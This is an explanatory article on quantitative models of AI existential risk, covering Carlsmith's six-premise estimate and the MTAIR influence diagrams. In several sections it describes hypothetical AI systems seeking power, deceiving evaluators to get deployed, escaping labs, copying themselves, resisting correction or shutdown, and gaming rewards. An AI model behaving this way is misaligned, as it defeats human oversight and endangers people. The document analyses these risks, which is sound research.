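# Quantitative models of AI catastrophe arguments: premises, scenarios and probability estimates

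## What does it take to turn an argument about AI catastrophe into a model?

Quantitative models of AI catastrophe arguments try to break down the case that advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe into steps and assign probabilities to them. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or permanent disempowerment. People made this case in prose for years before anyone put numbers on its steps, and most of the literature still has none. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes existing work on catastrophic AI risk as primarily qualitative, with few methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios or comparing them. Regulators have nonetheless begun to want such methods, and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on developers of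 the most advanced models to carry out "state of the art" risk modeling but does not define what that is.

### The informal argument

People may build AI systems that plan and act in the world better than humans do, and these systems' goals may differ from the ones their makers intended. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with power, meaning money, computing resources, influence over people and freedom from interference. A system with the wrong goals would therefore have a reason to gain and keep power, and if it were capable enough, humans could permanently lose control.

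Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts power-seeking AI with ordinary accidents. A power-seeking system would work against the people trying to contain it, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup.

The step about power rests on instrumental convergence. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated it in 2012, some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this conflates the claim that an aim would be useful to agents with the claim that they will pursue it. Money would help with many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for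 catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not establish this claim.

The objection is a fair complaint about missing proof, but a defender can answer that the step only has to be probable enough to worry about. The dispute is then over how probable it is. Other critics doubt that anyone can build systems this capable in the coming decades, or that a future without humans in charge would be bad. All of these critics reject the argument, but in a prose debate it takes some work to see that they reject different parts of it.

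### Arguments, scenarios and probabilities

A quantitative model of AI catastrophe combines an argument, a scenario and a set of probabilities. Researchers on criminal evidence know this combination well, because judges and lawyers mostly reason with arguments and stories, while DNA experts reason with numbers. *Arguments, scenarios and probabilities*, by Verheij, Bex and colleagues, analyses a Dutch murder case in all three styles, and much of the comparison also applies to AI.

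An argument gives premises that support a conclusion, and opponents can attack it at a particular point, as Thorstad does. But an argument need not describe a coherent course of events. Someone can give good reasons to think that advanced systems will seek power without explaining who deployed them, what they did first or why nobody switched them off.

A scenario puts events in order, which exposes gaps of that sort, but it also persuades too easily. Verheij and colleagues cite experiments from 1981 in which people believed a well-constructed fictional story more readily than a badly constructed true one. A story about AI also doesn't show how its probability changes as it becomes more detailed. Every detail that makes it more vivid also makes it less probable, or at best no more probable, because one more thing has to happen.

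Probabilities can express uncertainty, but a 10% chance of AI catastrophe, stated alone, gives readers no reasons to examine and no sequence of events to watch for. People also make mistakes when they reason with probabilities. In two notorious miscarriages of justice, the cases of Lucia de Berk in the Netherlands and Sally Clark in Britain, expert witnesses with statistical training made such mistakes.

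*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modeling as two tasks done together, mapping the causal steps from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each path is. By that standard, a score on a test of an AI system's capabilities is only one input to a risk estimate, because it leaves out who would use the capability, against what target and with what result.

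### Chains and alternative routes

A conditional probability is the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true. Take a toy version of the argument, with numbers picked for easy arithmetic:

1. By some agreed date, people build AI systems capable of overpowering humanity: 50%.
2. If they do, some of these systems seek power in ways nobody intended: 40%.
3. If both of those things happen, humanity permanently loses control: 30%.

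The chain rule of probability gives the chance that all three happen. Writing A, B and C for the steps, and reading the vertical bar as "given":

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06

Out of 100 imagined futures, 50 contain capable AI systems, in 20 of those 50 the systems also seek power, and 6 of those 20 end in loss of control, so the overall probability is 6%.

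It is easy to get the conditions wrong. If no step can happen without the steps before it, the unconditional probability is 20% for step 2 and 6% for step 3. Someone who multiplied the unconditional figures would get 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.6%, a tenth of the correct 6%, because they would count the doubt about step 1 three times and the doubt about step 2 twice. The direction of the condition also matters. The probability of power-seeking given capable systems is 40%, while the probability of capable systems given power-seeking is 100%. Verheij and colleagues warn of the same confusion in court, where people mistake the probability of a DNA match, given that the suspect left the trace, for the probability that the suspect left the trace, given a match.

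Similar chains appear across the field. Touzet and colleagues quote one for misuse from *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues. It multiplies three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm results if someone does.

Catastrophe might also come about without any power-seeking, for instance because people deliberately use AI to cause it. Put the chance of this second route at 5%, and suppose that it is independent of the first, meaning that news about one would not change the probability of the other. The quickest way to the chance of at least one is through the chance of neither:

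1 − (0.94 × 0.95) = 1 − 0.893 = 0.107

The total is now 10.7%, which is 6% plus 5% minus the 0.3% of cases in which both routes occur, because those cases would otherwise be counted twice.

An outcome is conjunctive if several things must all happen for it to occur, and disjunctive if any one of several is enough. Adding a required step to a model can lower the estimate but never raise it, and the reverse is true of adding an alternative route. The estimate therefore depends on which steps and routes the modeler includes, as well as on the numbers. Carlsmith acknowledges this, calling his own figure a lower bound because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of his premises were false.

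### One example in four forms

**Premise decomposition** is the method used in the numbered list above. The author splits a conclusion into steps, gives each step a probability conditional on the earlier ones, and multiplies the probabilities. Anyone can follow the calculation and substitute their own numbers. But the list covers only one route, so the author has to add the extra 5% afterwards as a correction.

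A **fault tree** starts from the unwanted event, which engineers call the top event, and traces it back to its causes through logic gates. Below an AND gate all the causes must occur; below an OR gate one is enough. Redrawn this way, the example has both routes in it:

- Existential catastrophe: 10.7% (OR gate)
  - Humanity loses control to power-seeking AI: 6% (AND gate)
    - Capable systems exist: 50%
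    - Some of them seek power, given that they exist: 40%
    - The power-seeking succeeds, given both: 30%
  - People deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe: 5%

Jackson and colleagues trace the first large-scale use of the method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts broke the catastrophic failure of a nuclear plant into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. They also used event trees, which instead work forward from a first mishap through the success or failure of each safeguard. Both methods assume that analysts can list in advance most of the ways a system might fail. That is roughly true of reactors, but Jackson and colleagues consider the assumption a poor fit for general-purpose AI systems that operate in open-ended environments.

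A **Bayesian network** is a diagram without loops in which every node has a table of probabilities conditional on the nodes that point to it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalized these networks as a language for reasoning under uncertainty. The toy example needs five nodes:

| Node | Nodes that point to it | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Capable systems | none | 50% |
| Power-seeking | Capable systems | 40% if they exist, otherwise 0% |
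| Loss of control | Power-seeking | 30% if it occurs, otherwise 0% |
| Deliberate misuse | none | 5% |
| Catastrophe | Loss of control; Deliberate misuse | 100% if either occurs, otherwise 0% |

Multiplying the matching entries from the tables gives the probability of any complete combination of true and false values. Adding up the probabilities of all the combinations that include a catastrophe gives 10.7% again.

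The network is worth the extra work when its factors depend on one another. Deliberate misuse on this scale presumably needs capable systems too. An arrow from "Capable systems" to "Deliberate misuse" can represent this, with the probability of misuse set at 10% if the systems exist and 0% if they do not. The overall probability of misuse is still 5%, but the total drops from 10.7% to 10.4% because the two routes are now more likely to occur together. The correction is small here but would be larger with higher probabilities.

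A network also supports reasoning from effects back to causes. In the version with independent routes, learning that a catastrophe has occurred raises the probability that humanity lost control to power-seeking AI from 6% to 56% (0.06 divided by 0.107). Learning that deliberate misuse also occurred lowers it back to 6%. This pattern is called explaining away, and Verheij and colleagues illustrate it with wet grass: once you know that the sprinklers were on, rain becomes a less likely cause. The drawback of a network is that its probability tables can become large. For a node with ten yes-or-no nodes pointing to it, somebody has to supply a probability for each of 1,024 combinations.

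An **influence diagram** shows uncertain quantities and decisions, with arrows from each one to those it bears on. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, describe it as a Bayesian network with added decision nodes, whose values somebody chooses. One intervention they consider is a review board that steers AI research away from risky projects. If such a board were added to the example, with an arrow to "Power-seeking", and cut that probability from 40% to 20%, the chain's probability would fall to 3% and the total to about 7.9% (1 − 0.97 × 0.95). Someone deciding whether to fund the board would want to know that it lowers the total by nearly three percentage points but does nothing about deliberate misuse. In either kind of diagram, an arrow may mean only that learning about one thing should change what one expects of the other, not that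 one causes the other.

### What the numbers mean

Traditional risk assessment in engineering can draw on records of past failures. No comparable record exists for AI systems taking control from humanity, and nobody can run repeated trials to see how often it happens. The probabilities in these models are degrees of belief, which express how confident a person is in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who puts step 2 at 40% thinks it is about as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn in which 40 of the 100 balls are red. Touzet and colleagues recommend this reading for AI because long-run frequencies often don't apply and because it lets people revise a probability as evidence comes in.

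Even forensic calculations contain such judgments. In the Dutch case, the chance that a random man's DNA would match the trace was about 1 in 1,500 billion billion, based on solid statistics. To calculate the probability that the suspect was the source, Verheij and colleagues also needed a starting probability. They set it at 1 in 8,001 by assuming that 8,000 other men were equally likely to be the source. The assumption is crude but hardly matters, since a match that rare would overwhelm a starting probability a thousand times lower. Arguments about AI catastrophe have no evidence of comparable strength, so the answer still depends largely on what a person assumes at the start.

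The rules of probability can show that a set of beliefs is inconsistent, but they cannot supply the beliefs. Carlsmith asks readers to hold his numbers "very lightly" and gives them because he thinks a phrase such as "significant risk" communicates less and is harder to disagree with productively. Touzet and colleagues favor quantification but warn that people tend to give numbers too much weight, especially when they look precise. For example, the toy total of 10.7% has three significant digits, although the four guesses behind it have only one each.

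### The main models

Barrett and Baum published their fault-tree model of superintelligence in 2016. Carlsmith's six-premise argument followed in April 2021, and the influence diagrams of the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) date from 2021 and 2022. Newer work from 2025 includes *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, published in April, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, published in December by the non-profit SaferAI. In 2026 Jackson and colleagues chose two current proposals for comparison: a scenario-based framework for estimating risk and a Bayesian network for setting risk thresholds.

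## How does Carlsmith's six-premise argument reach its estimate?

Carlsmith wrote his 2021 report for Worldview Investigations, a project of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, where he worked. In his announcement of the draft, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), he described its views as rough, unstable and his own rather than the foundation's. He broke what he saw as the core argument for worrying about misaligned AI into premises about the period up to 2070, and judged how likely each one was. Multiplying his credences, or degrees of belief, gives a probability of about 5% that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by then.

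### The terms of the argument

The argument is about APS systems, Carlsmith's term for systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It doesn't have to be good at all of them, so the bar is lower than for superintelligence. Carlsmith deliberately set a low bar and warns that some systems that meet it might not be very threatening, even in large numbers.

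A system does agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model is good enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power. Such a system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plans its moves but lacks strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the board. A language model that writes a good business plan on request isn't doing agentic planning unless it uses plans to choose its own actions.

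Carlsmith calls behavior misaligned if the designers did not intend it and it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. An AI system that buys the wrong stock while trying to make money for its owner has made a mistake, but it is not misaligned, because its objectives are fine. A system is fully PS-aligned (PS stands for power-seeking) if it would not seek power in misaligned ways on any physically possible input. It is practically PS-aligned if it does not seek power in misaligned ways on any input it will in fact receive. A trading system that would move its owner's money into its own account if it received a certain password is not fully PS-aligned, but it is practically PS-aligned as long as the password never reaches it. Practical PS-alignment therefore depends on where people use a system and how well they control its inputs, as well as on the system itself.

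Carlsmith also uses "incentives" in an unusually broad sense. If people want tables, and the cheapest way to make them is from flammable wood, he says there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. In the same way, companies could have incentives to build APS systems when all they want is cheap automation.

### The six premises and their product

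Each credence in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true, and each running product is the probability that every premise up to that point is true.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned if deployed than ones that would not be but are at least superficially attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
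| 4. Some deployed APS systems receive inputs on which they seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways, together causing more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking scales, in aggregate, to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Premises 3 and 5 lower Carlsmith's estimate the most. If he were certain of both and changed nothing else, his estimate would be 32%. He arrives at 5% mainly because he thinks that alignment may turn out to be manageable, and that people may regain control if it does not.

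### Whether people build APS systems

Carlsmith assigns a credence of 65% to premise 1, that APS systems become feasible by 2070. He discusses it briefly, relying on forecasts available in April 2021. Ajeya Cotra's model for Open Philanthropy, which extrapolated from machine learning trends and used the human brain as an anchor, produced a probability of more than 65% for "transformative AI" by 2070. The median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was a 54% chance of machines matching human intelligence by 2040.

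Expert opinion was harder to use because, as Carlsmith points out, the forecasts were inconsistent. In 2017 the median expert gave more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on the question, to machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066. The median for the "full automation of labor" by the same year was 3% or 10%. Carlsmith gives the exact figures little weight. He could imagine an estimate somewhat below 65%, but he considers anything under 10% "weirdly confident." He also invites readers to substitute their own forecast or a different milestone.

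Carlsmith assigns 80% to premise 2, that there are strong incentives to build APS systems. His main reason is that planning and strategic awareness are useful. Running a company, designing experiments and winning elections all involve choosing actions for their consequences in a complicated world, and people will want to automate such work. He also gives some weight to the possibility that the most efficient way to automate many tasks is to train a general planner and then adapt it to each one, and to the possibility that planning emerges in sophisticated systems whether or not anyone wants it.

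The remaining 20% is mostly for the possibility that planning and strategic awareness are not very useful for these tasks. Perhaps collections of narrow systems will do most of the work instead. Carlsmith thinks people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a machine will need for a task that humans do in a particular way. For example, he found it unclear whether the systems that wrote complex code or played StarCraft in 2021 were planning at all, though one might have expected both tasks to require high-level planning.

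That would make premise 2 false only if the collections were not APS systems themselves. Carlsmith imagines replacing a chief executive with several programs: one generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third checks whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides them into tasks. No single program is trying to maximize the company's earnings, but together they plan strategically toward that goal.

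### Why alignment might fall behind

Most of the report deals with premise 3, that it is much harder to build a useful system that will not seek power in practice than to build one that will seek power but that somebody would still want to deploy. Carlsmith gives this premise a 40% probability of being true.

Carlsmith first connects bad objectives with power-seeking through his own version of instrumental convergence. If an APS system plans strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives, he argues, we should by default expect it to seek power in misaligned ways on at least some inputs. He presents this as an empirical hypothesis that could be wrong. His evidence includes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room. The agents learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place, although they were rewarded only for hiding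 or finding. This is weak evidence about more advanced systems, and Carlsmith adds that the researchers were not trying to discourage the agents from taking control of objects.

Carlsmith also considers the objection that people often don't seek power. He replies that most people don't try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. How hard someone pursues power depends on their abilities, opportunities and values. This is compatible with Thorstad's bank example, since Carlsmith agrees that many people treat ethical limits as important in themselves. Premise 3 then depends on whether developers can reliably give AI systems comparable limits.

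Carlsmith sees two general obstacles to controlling a system's objectives. One is that developers usually reward something that only correlates with what they want. In a simulated boat race, an AI system rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. The other is that a system may learn the wrong objective even when the reward is exactly right. If developers train a system to find the exits of mazes, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze, the system may learn to look for green arrows instead. Nobody would notice until it entered a maze with the arrow somewhere else.

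Engineers usually correct such faults through testing, but Carlsmith expects three difficulties that most other technologies do not have. Developers often don't understand how machine learning systems work. A strategically aware system with the wrong objectives may also have reason to behave well during tests so that it gets deployed. And mistakes may be hard to reverse, because a system that has copied itself onto other computers may be as hard to contain as an escaped virus.

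For these reasons, Carlsmith thinks full PS-alignment will be very difficult. He still gives premise 3 less than even odds, because developers have many other ways to achieve practical PS-alignment. They could build systems that are specialized or pursue only short-term objectives, limit their capabilities, and monitor them with help from other AI systems. He also finds it plausible that training strongly against visible power-seeking "goes a long way."

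The estimate falls further because a misaligned system must also look attractive to deploy. Nobody will buy a house-cleaning robot that kills cats, so the dangerous systems are the useful ones that behave well in tests. A system might pass those tests by deliberately deceiving people, but Carlsmith calls this "a fairly specific behavior." The system would have to care about what happens after the test, expect to gain enough from deployment, and evade people who are looking for such deception.

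He then explains how people might deploy dangerous systems even without being deceived. In his example, scientists breed chimpanzees much smarter than humans. The chimpanzees will design vaccines or win elections in exchange for food and entertainment, but would take power if they saw a good chance. At first the scientists keep them in a laboratory. Then a pandemic starts, or a rival country begins to use its own chimpanzees, and it becomes hard to refuse the chimpanzees' help. Some people might similarly use APS systems that they know or strongly suspect are unsafe.

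### From a trillion dollars of damage to disempowerment

Premise 4, to which Carlsmith assigns 65%, is that deployed APS systems will seek power in misaligned ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total. If the earlier premises are true, tempting but misaligned systems are easier to build than safe ones, and there are strong incentives to use them. Many companies and governments will eventually be able to do so, and some will be less careful than others. Developers who hold back out of caution may fall behind those who don't. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, where those who create the risk bear only part of the harm.

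He has three reasons for the other 35%. He expects many "warning shots," smaller incidents in which weaker systems lie, break out of restricted environments or gain unauthorized access to resources. People may respond to these in time. The misaligned systems may also have short time horizons or limited abilities. Finally, companies, regulators and customers all have reasons to prevent a trillion-dollar failure.

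For scale, Carlsmith lists the costs of earlier disasters in 2021 dollars: about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina, $770 billion for Chernobyl, and $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States alone. His threshold is about six times the cost of Katrina, or a sixteenth of the US cost of Covid-19. A disaster of that size would be terrible, but countries have recovered from larger ones.

The $1 trillion damage threshold in premise 4 mainly affects how the doubt is divided between premises 4 and 5. Disempowering nearly all of humanity would almost certainly cause more than $1 trillion of damage, so premise 4 would almost certainly hold in any scenario that ends in disempowerment. Carlsmith's credences for the two premises multiply to 26%. If he had set the threshold at $100 billion, he might have assigned 80% to premise 4. To be consistent, he would then have had to assign 32.5% to premise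 5, because 0.80 × 0.325 is also 0.26. The threshold affects the final estimate only if it leads someone to judge the two premises inconsistently.

Carlsmith assigns a 40% probability to premise 5, that the power-seeking grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power. This could happen without a single AI system taking over the world, because many misaligned systems could compete with one another while humans lost influence over the outcome. Similarly, chimpanzees have no say in how the world is run, even though no single person rules it.

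He questions how a system that tried to gain power would succeed. It would need money, computing resources, and control of factories or workers. It would also face human institutions with better defenses than they had in 2021 and with AI systems of their own. Being smarter than any individual person would not guarantee victory over a well-equipped government. A serious disaster may also lead people to overcome their usual reluctance to cooperate. He mentions that some countries retreated from nuclear power after high-profile accidents and that people have generally avoided human cloning.

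On the other side, he describes several ways in which correction could fail:

- AI capabilities may advance so fast that institutions don't have time to learn from failures.
- Safer systems may be more expensive or less capable, which would put careful users at a disadvantage.
- Some systems may behave well for years after deployment and seek power only once other failures have weakened human institutions.

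He also doubts that warnings alone would be enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, but emissions were still not under control when he wrote.

Premise 5 also shows why the credences have to be conditional. If misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, people have probably ignored or mishandled the earlier warnings, which makes them more likely to mishandle the next stage too. Carlsmith says that by then "things are looking dire." In his numbers, a world that reaches the trillion-dollar threshold through the first four premises has a 38% chance of ending in existential catastrophe (0.40 × 0.95), so people still recover in most such worlds.

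### Whether disempowerment would be catastrophic

Carlsmith gives premise 6 a probability of 95%, although he admits he hasn't thought about it very much. He defines an existential catastrophe, much as the philosopher Toby Ord does, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. Losing power to AI systems would not count if those systems went on to create a future about as good as the one humans would have made.

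Some people expect this because they believe that sufficiently intelligent agents will discover what is objectively right and be moved to do it. Carlsmith is not convinced. If someone programs an AI system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will not cause it to see that it ought to win, or that it ought to reduce poverty instead. He takes some other reasons for optimism more seriously, such as the possibility that the AI systems are conscious and lead good lives, or that they share some human values.

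Carlsmith objects to humans losing power to AI by accident, before they understand what they are giving up. He allows that sufficiently sophisticated systems might deserve moral consideration and even political rights, and that sharing power with them may turn out to be the right choice.

### How much weight Carlsmith puts on the number

Carlsmith tested his estimate by putting low and high credences into the six premises, and the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The differences in credence for each premise do not have to be large to produce this range, since six premises at 46% each multiply to about 1% and six at 86% each multiply to about 40%. Neither set would look absurd given the reasons he offers. Sampling each credence from a range of values narrowed the spread somewhat but did not capture certain correlations.

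Even Carlsmith's central estimate moved between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Small differences from his 5% therefore mean little, as the AI researcher Rohin Shah points out in the Alignment Newsletter. Shah got 3%, and later about 4%, from his own inputs.

Carlsmith has two doubts about the argument as a whole, which apply even if each premise looks reasonable. The picture strikes him as "a very specific way things could go," and he suspects that most such visions of the future turn out to be wrong, often in ways that nobody discussed. He also notes that he mostly talks about these issues with friends and colleagues who worry about them, and that he himself chose to work on existential risk. He says he tried to account for them "hazily," so his credences already reflect some of this doubt, but readers cannot tell how much.

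The vague wording of the premises is another limit. It would be hard to settle a prediction market on whether alignment was "much harder" or an incentive was "strong," and two people who disagree about a credence may have different claims in mind. Carlsmith still prefers numbers to vague phrases, but he encourages others to make the premises more precise. To partly check how framing affects the estimate, he restated the argument with three premises and with positively worded premises.

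### What the product leaves out

Carlsmith calls the product a lower bound because the premises leave out some routes to catastrophe. People might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in premise 2. A system might escape from a laboratory even if nobody would choose to deploy it, so it would not need to be attractive to deploy, as premise 3 requires. Systems that don't meet his definition of APS could also seek power. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases, bringing the total to 6% or 7%, although he calls the adjustment "especially unprincipled."

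The adjustment does not cover catastrophes without misaligned power-seeking, such as AI giving too much power to the wrong people. The estimate also covers only the period up to 2070, and Carlsmith says a later date would raise it.

Someone who accepts Carlsmith's credences should treat 5% as a lower bound on the total risk from power-seeking AI by 2070. But if his credences are too high, the true probability could be well below 5%, even with the missing scenarios included.

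### The revision to over 10%

In May 2022, about a year after making the report public, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, which remains the report's latest figure. The note does not explain the increase or give new credences for the premises, so readers cannot tell which of his views had changed. The credences in the report still multiply to about 5%.

Certainty about premise 1 would raise the product only to 7.9%, so shorter timelines could take it past 10% only if they also raised later credences, for example by leaving more years before 2070 in which things could go wrong. Raising the credence in premise 3 or premise 5 alone could bring the product to 10%, but that credence would have to go from 40% to about 78%. Smaller increases across several credences would also be enough. Credences of 80%, 80%, 50%, 70%, 50% and 95% give 10.6%, and none is more than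 15 points above the original, so someone could double the estimate without feeling that they had changed their mind about any one premise.

A year later, Carlsmith discussed such changes in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He explains that a consistent person should never think a credence is more than 50% likely to double later. If someone at 5% saw a 60% chance of reaching 10%, their possible future credences would average at least 6%, so their current credence should already be at least that high. The rule still allows a substantial chance of doubling, so his own move from 5% to over 10% does not prove that the first estimate was careless.

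Carlsmith adds that some people should expect to become more worried before they become less so. His own estimate could move this way. In 2021 he thought it 65% likely that APS systems would be feasible by 2070. If he learned for certain that they would be, the product of his six probabilities would rise from 5.1% to 7.9%. If he learned that they would not be, it would fall to zero. The rise is more likely than the fall but smaller, so the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still 5.1%.

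In the essay, Carlsmith also writes that for years he accepted the argument intellectually but still had a gut feeling that the world would stay normal, which he treated as a reason for doubt. By 2023 he gave that feeling less weight, partly because people often fail to feel the reality of things they know are coming, such as war or their own death. This change bears on his earlier suspicion that visions of the future like his tend to be wrong, though it does not show which premise's probability he had revised.

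In March 2023, Carlsmith also announced a version of the report less than half as long, in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. It was to appear in *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press collection co-edited by David Thorstad. In the conclusion, he compares developing AI to building "a second advanced species" that people do not yet understand and may not be able to control.

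## What did the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project build, and how far did it get with numbers?

Carlsmith's premises describe one route to catastrophe. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) tried to map rival routes as well, along with people's disagreements about them, and planned to add probabilities afterwards. The later working calculation is much smaller and replaces most of the map with Carlsmith's six premises.

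### The 2019 map

MTAIR grew out of a diagram that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019). They wrote that there were many arguments for AI risk but little analysis of why someone would favor one over another. The diagram and its notes cover fifteen disputed questions, such as whether current machine learning techniques can scale up to human-level ability and whether AI capabilities will grow gradually or in a sudden jump.

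One question is whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will act like a single agent with goals. Cottier and Shah define AGI as a system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. A system could meet this definition without being an agent. The main alternative they consider is "comprehensive AI services," a broad collection of specialized systems that together do the same work.

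The answer affects which safety research looks worthwhile. Someone who expects an agent has more reason to fear a superintelligence that resists correction, and may want something close to a mathematical proof of safety before anyone builds it. If they expect a collection of services instead, they can rely more on finding and fixing problems along the way. A disagreement about research funding may therefore come from a disagreement about agency. MTAIR calls such a question a crux, because a different answer would change someone's view of the conclusion.

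In their diagram, Cottier and Shah left out claims that seemed uncontroversial among AI safety researchers. They focused on AI systems that work against humans, so they excluded people misusing AI. A reader pointed out that they had also omitted social questions, including whether AI developers will be careful without outside pressure.

The arrows stand for evidence or loose relationships, not strict logical implications. When another reader asked about an arrow from agentive AI to humans losing out economically, one of the two authors replied that he could no longer be certain why it was there, because he had not written down the reason in detail a few months earlier. He had also left out a weaker connection to stay within the diagram's "clutter budget." A probability attached to such an arrow would also be hard to explain later unless somebody recorded the reasoning.

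### The team and its plan

The MTAIR team introduced its work in August 2021 in the first of a series of online posts. Daniel Eth of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, David Manheim, and Aryeh Englander of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory led the project, and Cottier was a member. The laboratory funded the project for one year, while members from elsewhere volunteered. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker associated with effective altruism, later supported most of the outside members. Englander continued with a grant from the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy.

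The team planned to first build a qualitative map of hypotheses, disagreements, safety research and catastrophe scenarios, based on the literature and comments from other researchers. It would then turn the map into a quantitative model by asking experts for probabilities and other judgments.

A user of the finished model could have accepted one expert's numbers, averaged several experts' numbers or entered different ones. The software would then have run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for the inputs and calculates the result, to produce a distribution of possible outputs. The outputs would have included the probability of transformative AI by a certain date, of a particular catastrophe, or of a safety approach preventing one. The team also wanted to answer questions such as how the value of investing in an alignment strategy would change if computer hardware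 improved faster than expected.

### How to read the diagrams

The team drew its influence diagrams in Analytica, a commercial program for building decision models. The main symbols are as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Oval or rounded rectangle with a thin outline | A variable, such as a hypothesis, a crux or an uncertain quantity |
| Rounded rectangle with a bold outline | A module, which opens into a diagram of its own |
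| Small square | An AND, OR or NOT relationship |
| Node with its name in italics | A copy of a node from elsewhere in the model |
| Arrow from A to B | Information about A affects the probability of B |
| Arrowhead with no visible node at the other end | A connection to another part of the model |

As in other influence diagrams, arrows show the direction of inference and need not represent causes. For example, how fast human intelligence evolved may be evidence about how hard it is to improve intelligence. It can therefore have an arrow leading to a node about AI progress, even though it won't cause that progress.

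A funder cannot predict the effect of an intervention from a diagram that shows only which facts are evidence for others. A falling barometer, for example, is good evidence of rain, but moving its needle by hand won't change the weather. Some of MTAIR's arrows do represent causes, so a user would have to check which ones do before relying on them to compare policies.

The model has no loops. Analytica sometimes draws a double-headed arrow between two modules because one contains a copy of a node from the other, but this does not mean that influence runs both ways.

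### The modules, from analogies to failure

The model's central milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which plays much the same role as AGI does in the 2019 map. The team treats HLMI as a precursor to transformative AI and a likely cause of it.

The first module, **analogies and general priors**, collects broad assumptions about intelligence and comparisons with other cases, such as human evolution. These influence what people expect about the arrival of HLMI and the speed of later progress, often without their saying so.

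**Paths to HLMI** covers how and when people might build HLMI. Its inputs include progress in hardware, AI research and neuroscience, and competition between developers. Analytica's *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?* reproduces one part of the diagram, which sets out the evidence on how fast the cost of computation will fall.

**Takeoff and discontinuities** covers how quickly capabilities will advance. One crux is whether small improvements in intelligence are easy to make. In the diagram, recent progress in machine learning supports the view that they are, which would make rapid further progress more likely.

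**Learned optimization**, or mesa-optimization, concerns systems that acquire their own objectives during training. Cottier and Shah give the historical example of natural selection, which optimized humans for reproduction but produced people who also pursue pleasure when it doesn't help them reproduce.

**Safety agendas** are programs of research that might prevent such problems. A decision node represents investment in them. The model includes two general ways to avoid misaligned HLMI:

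- Developers can align it in advance. They would need to choose the right objective (outer alignment) and make sure that the trained system actually adopts it (inner alignment). Carlsmith's boat-race example is a failure of outer alignment, and his maze example is a failure of inner alignment. Developers may also need foundational research into what intelligence and agency are.
- Developers can correct problems as they appear. This requires a system that is corrigible, meaning that it helps people correct it or at least does not resist.

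**Failure modes** are the scenarios at the end of the model, in which these efforts fail.

MTAIR's map covers a much wider range of questions than Carlsmith's list. His third premise, on the difficulty of alignment, is assigned a single probability but covers several of MTAIR's modules. The map shows what someone might consider when choosing that probability, but it also gives them many more places to make a mistake or leave something out.

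### From agency to catastrophe

The team gave an example of how the debates connect. One debate is whether HLMI will be agentive, which would make it more likely to try to modify itself or design a successor. Another is whether such attempts could work. Both affect the chance of a very fast takeoff, in which AI capabilities grow explosively, and a fast takeoff in turn affects the chance of catastrophe.

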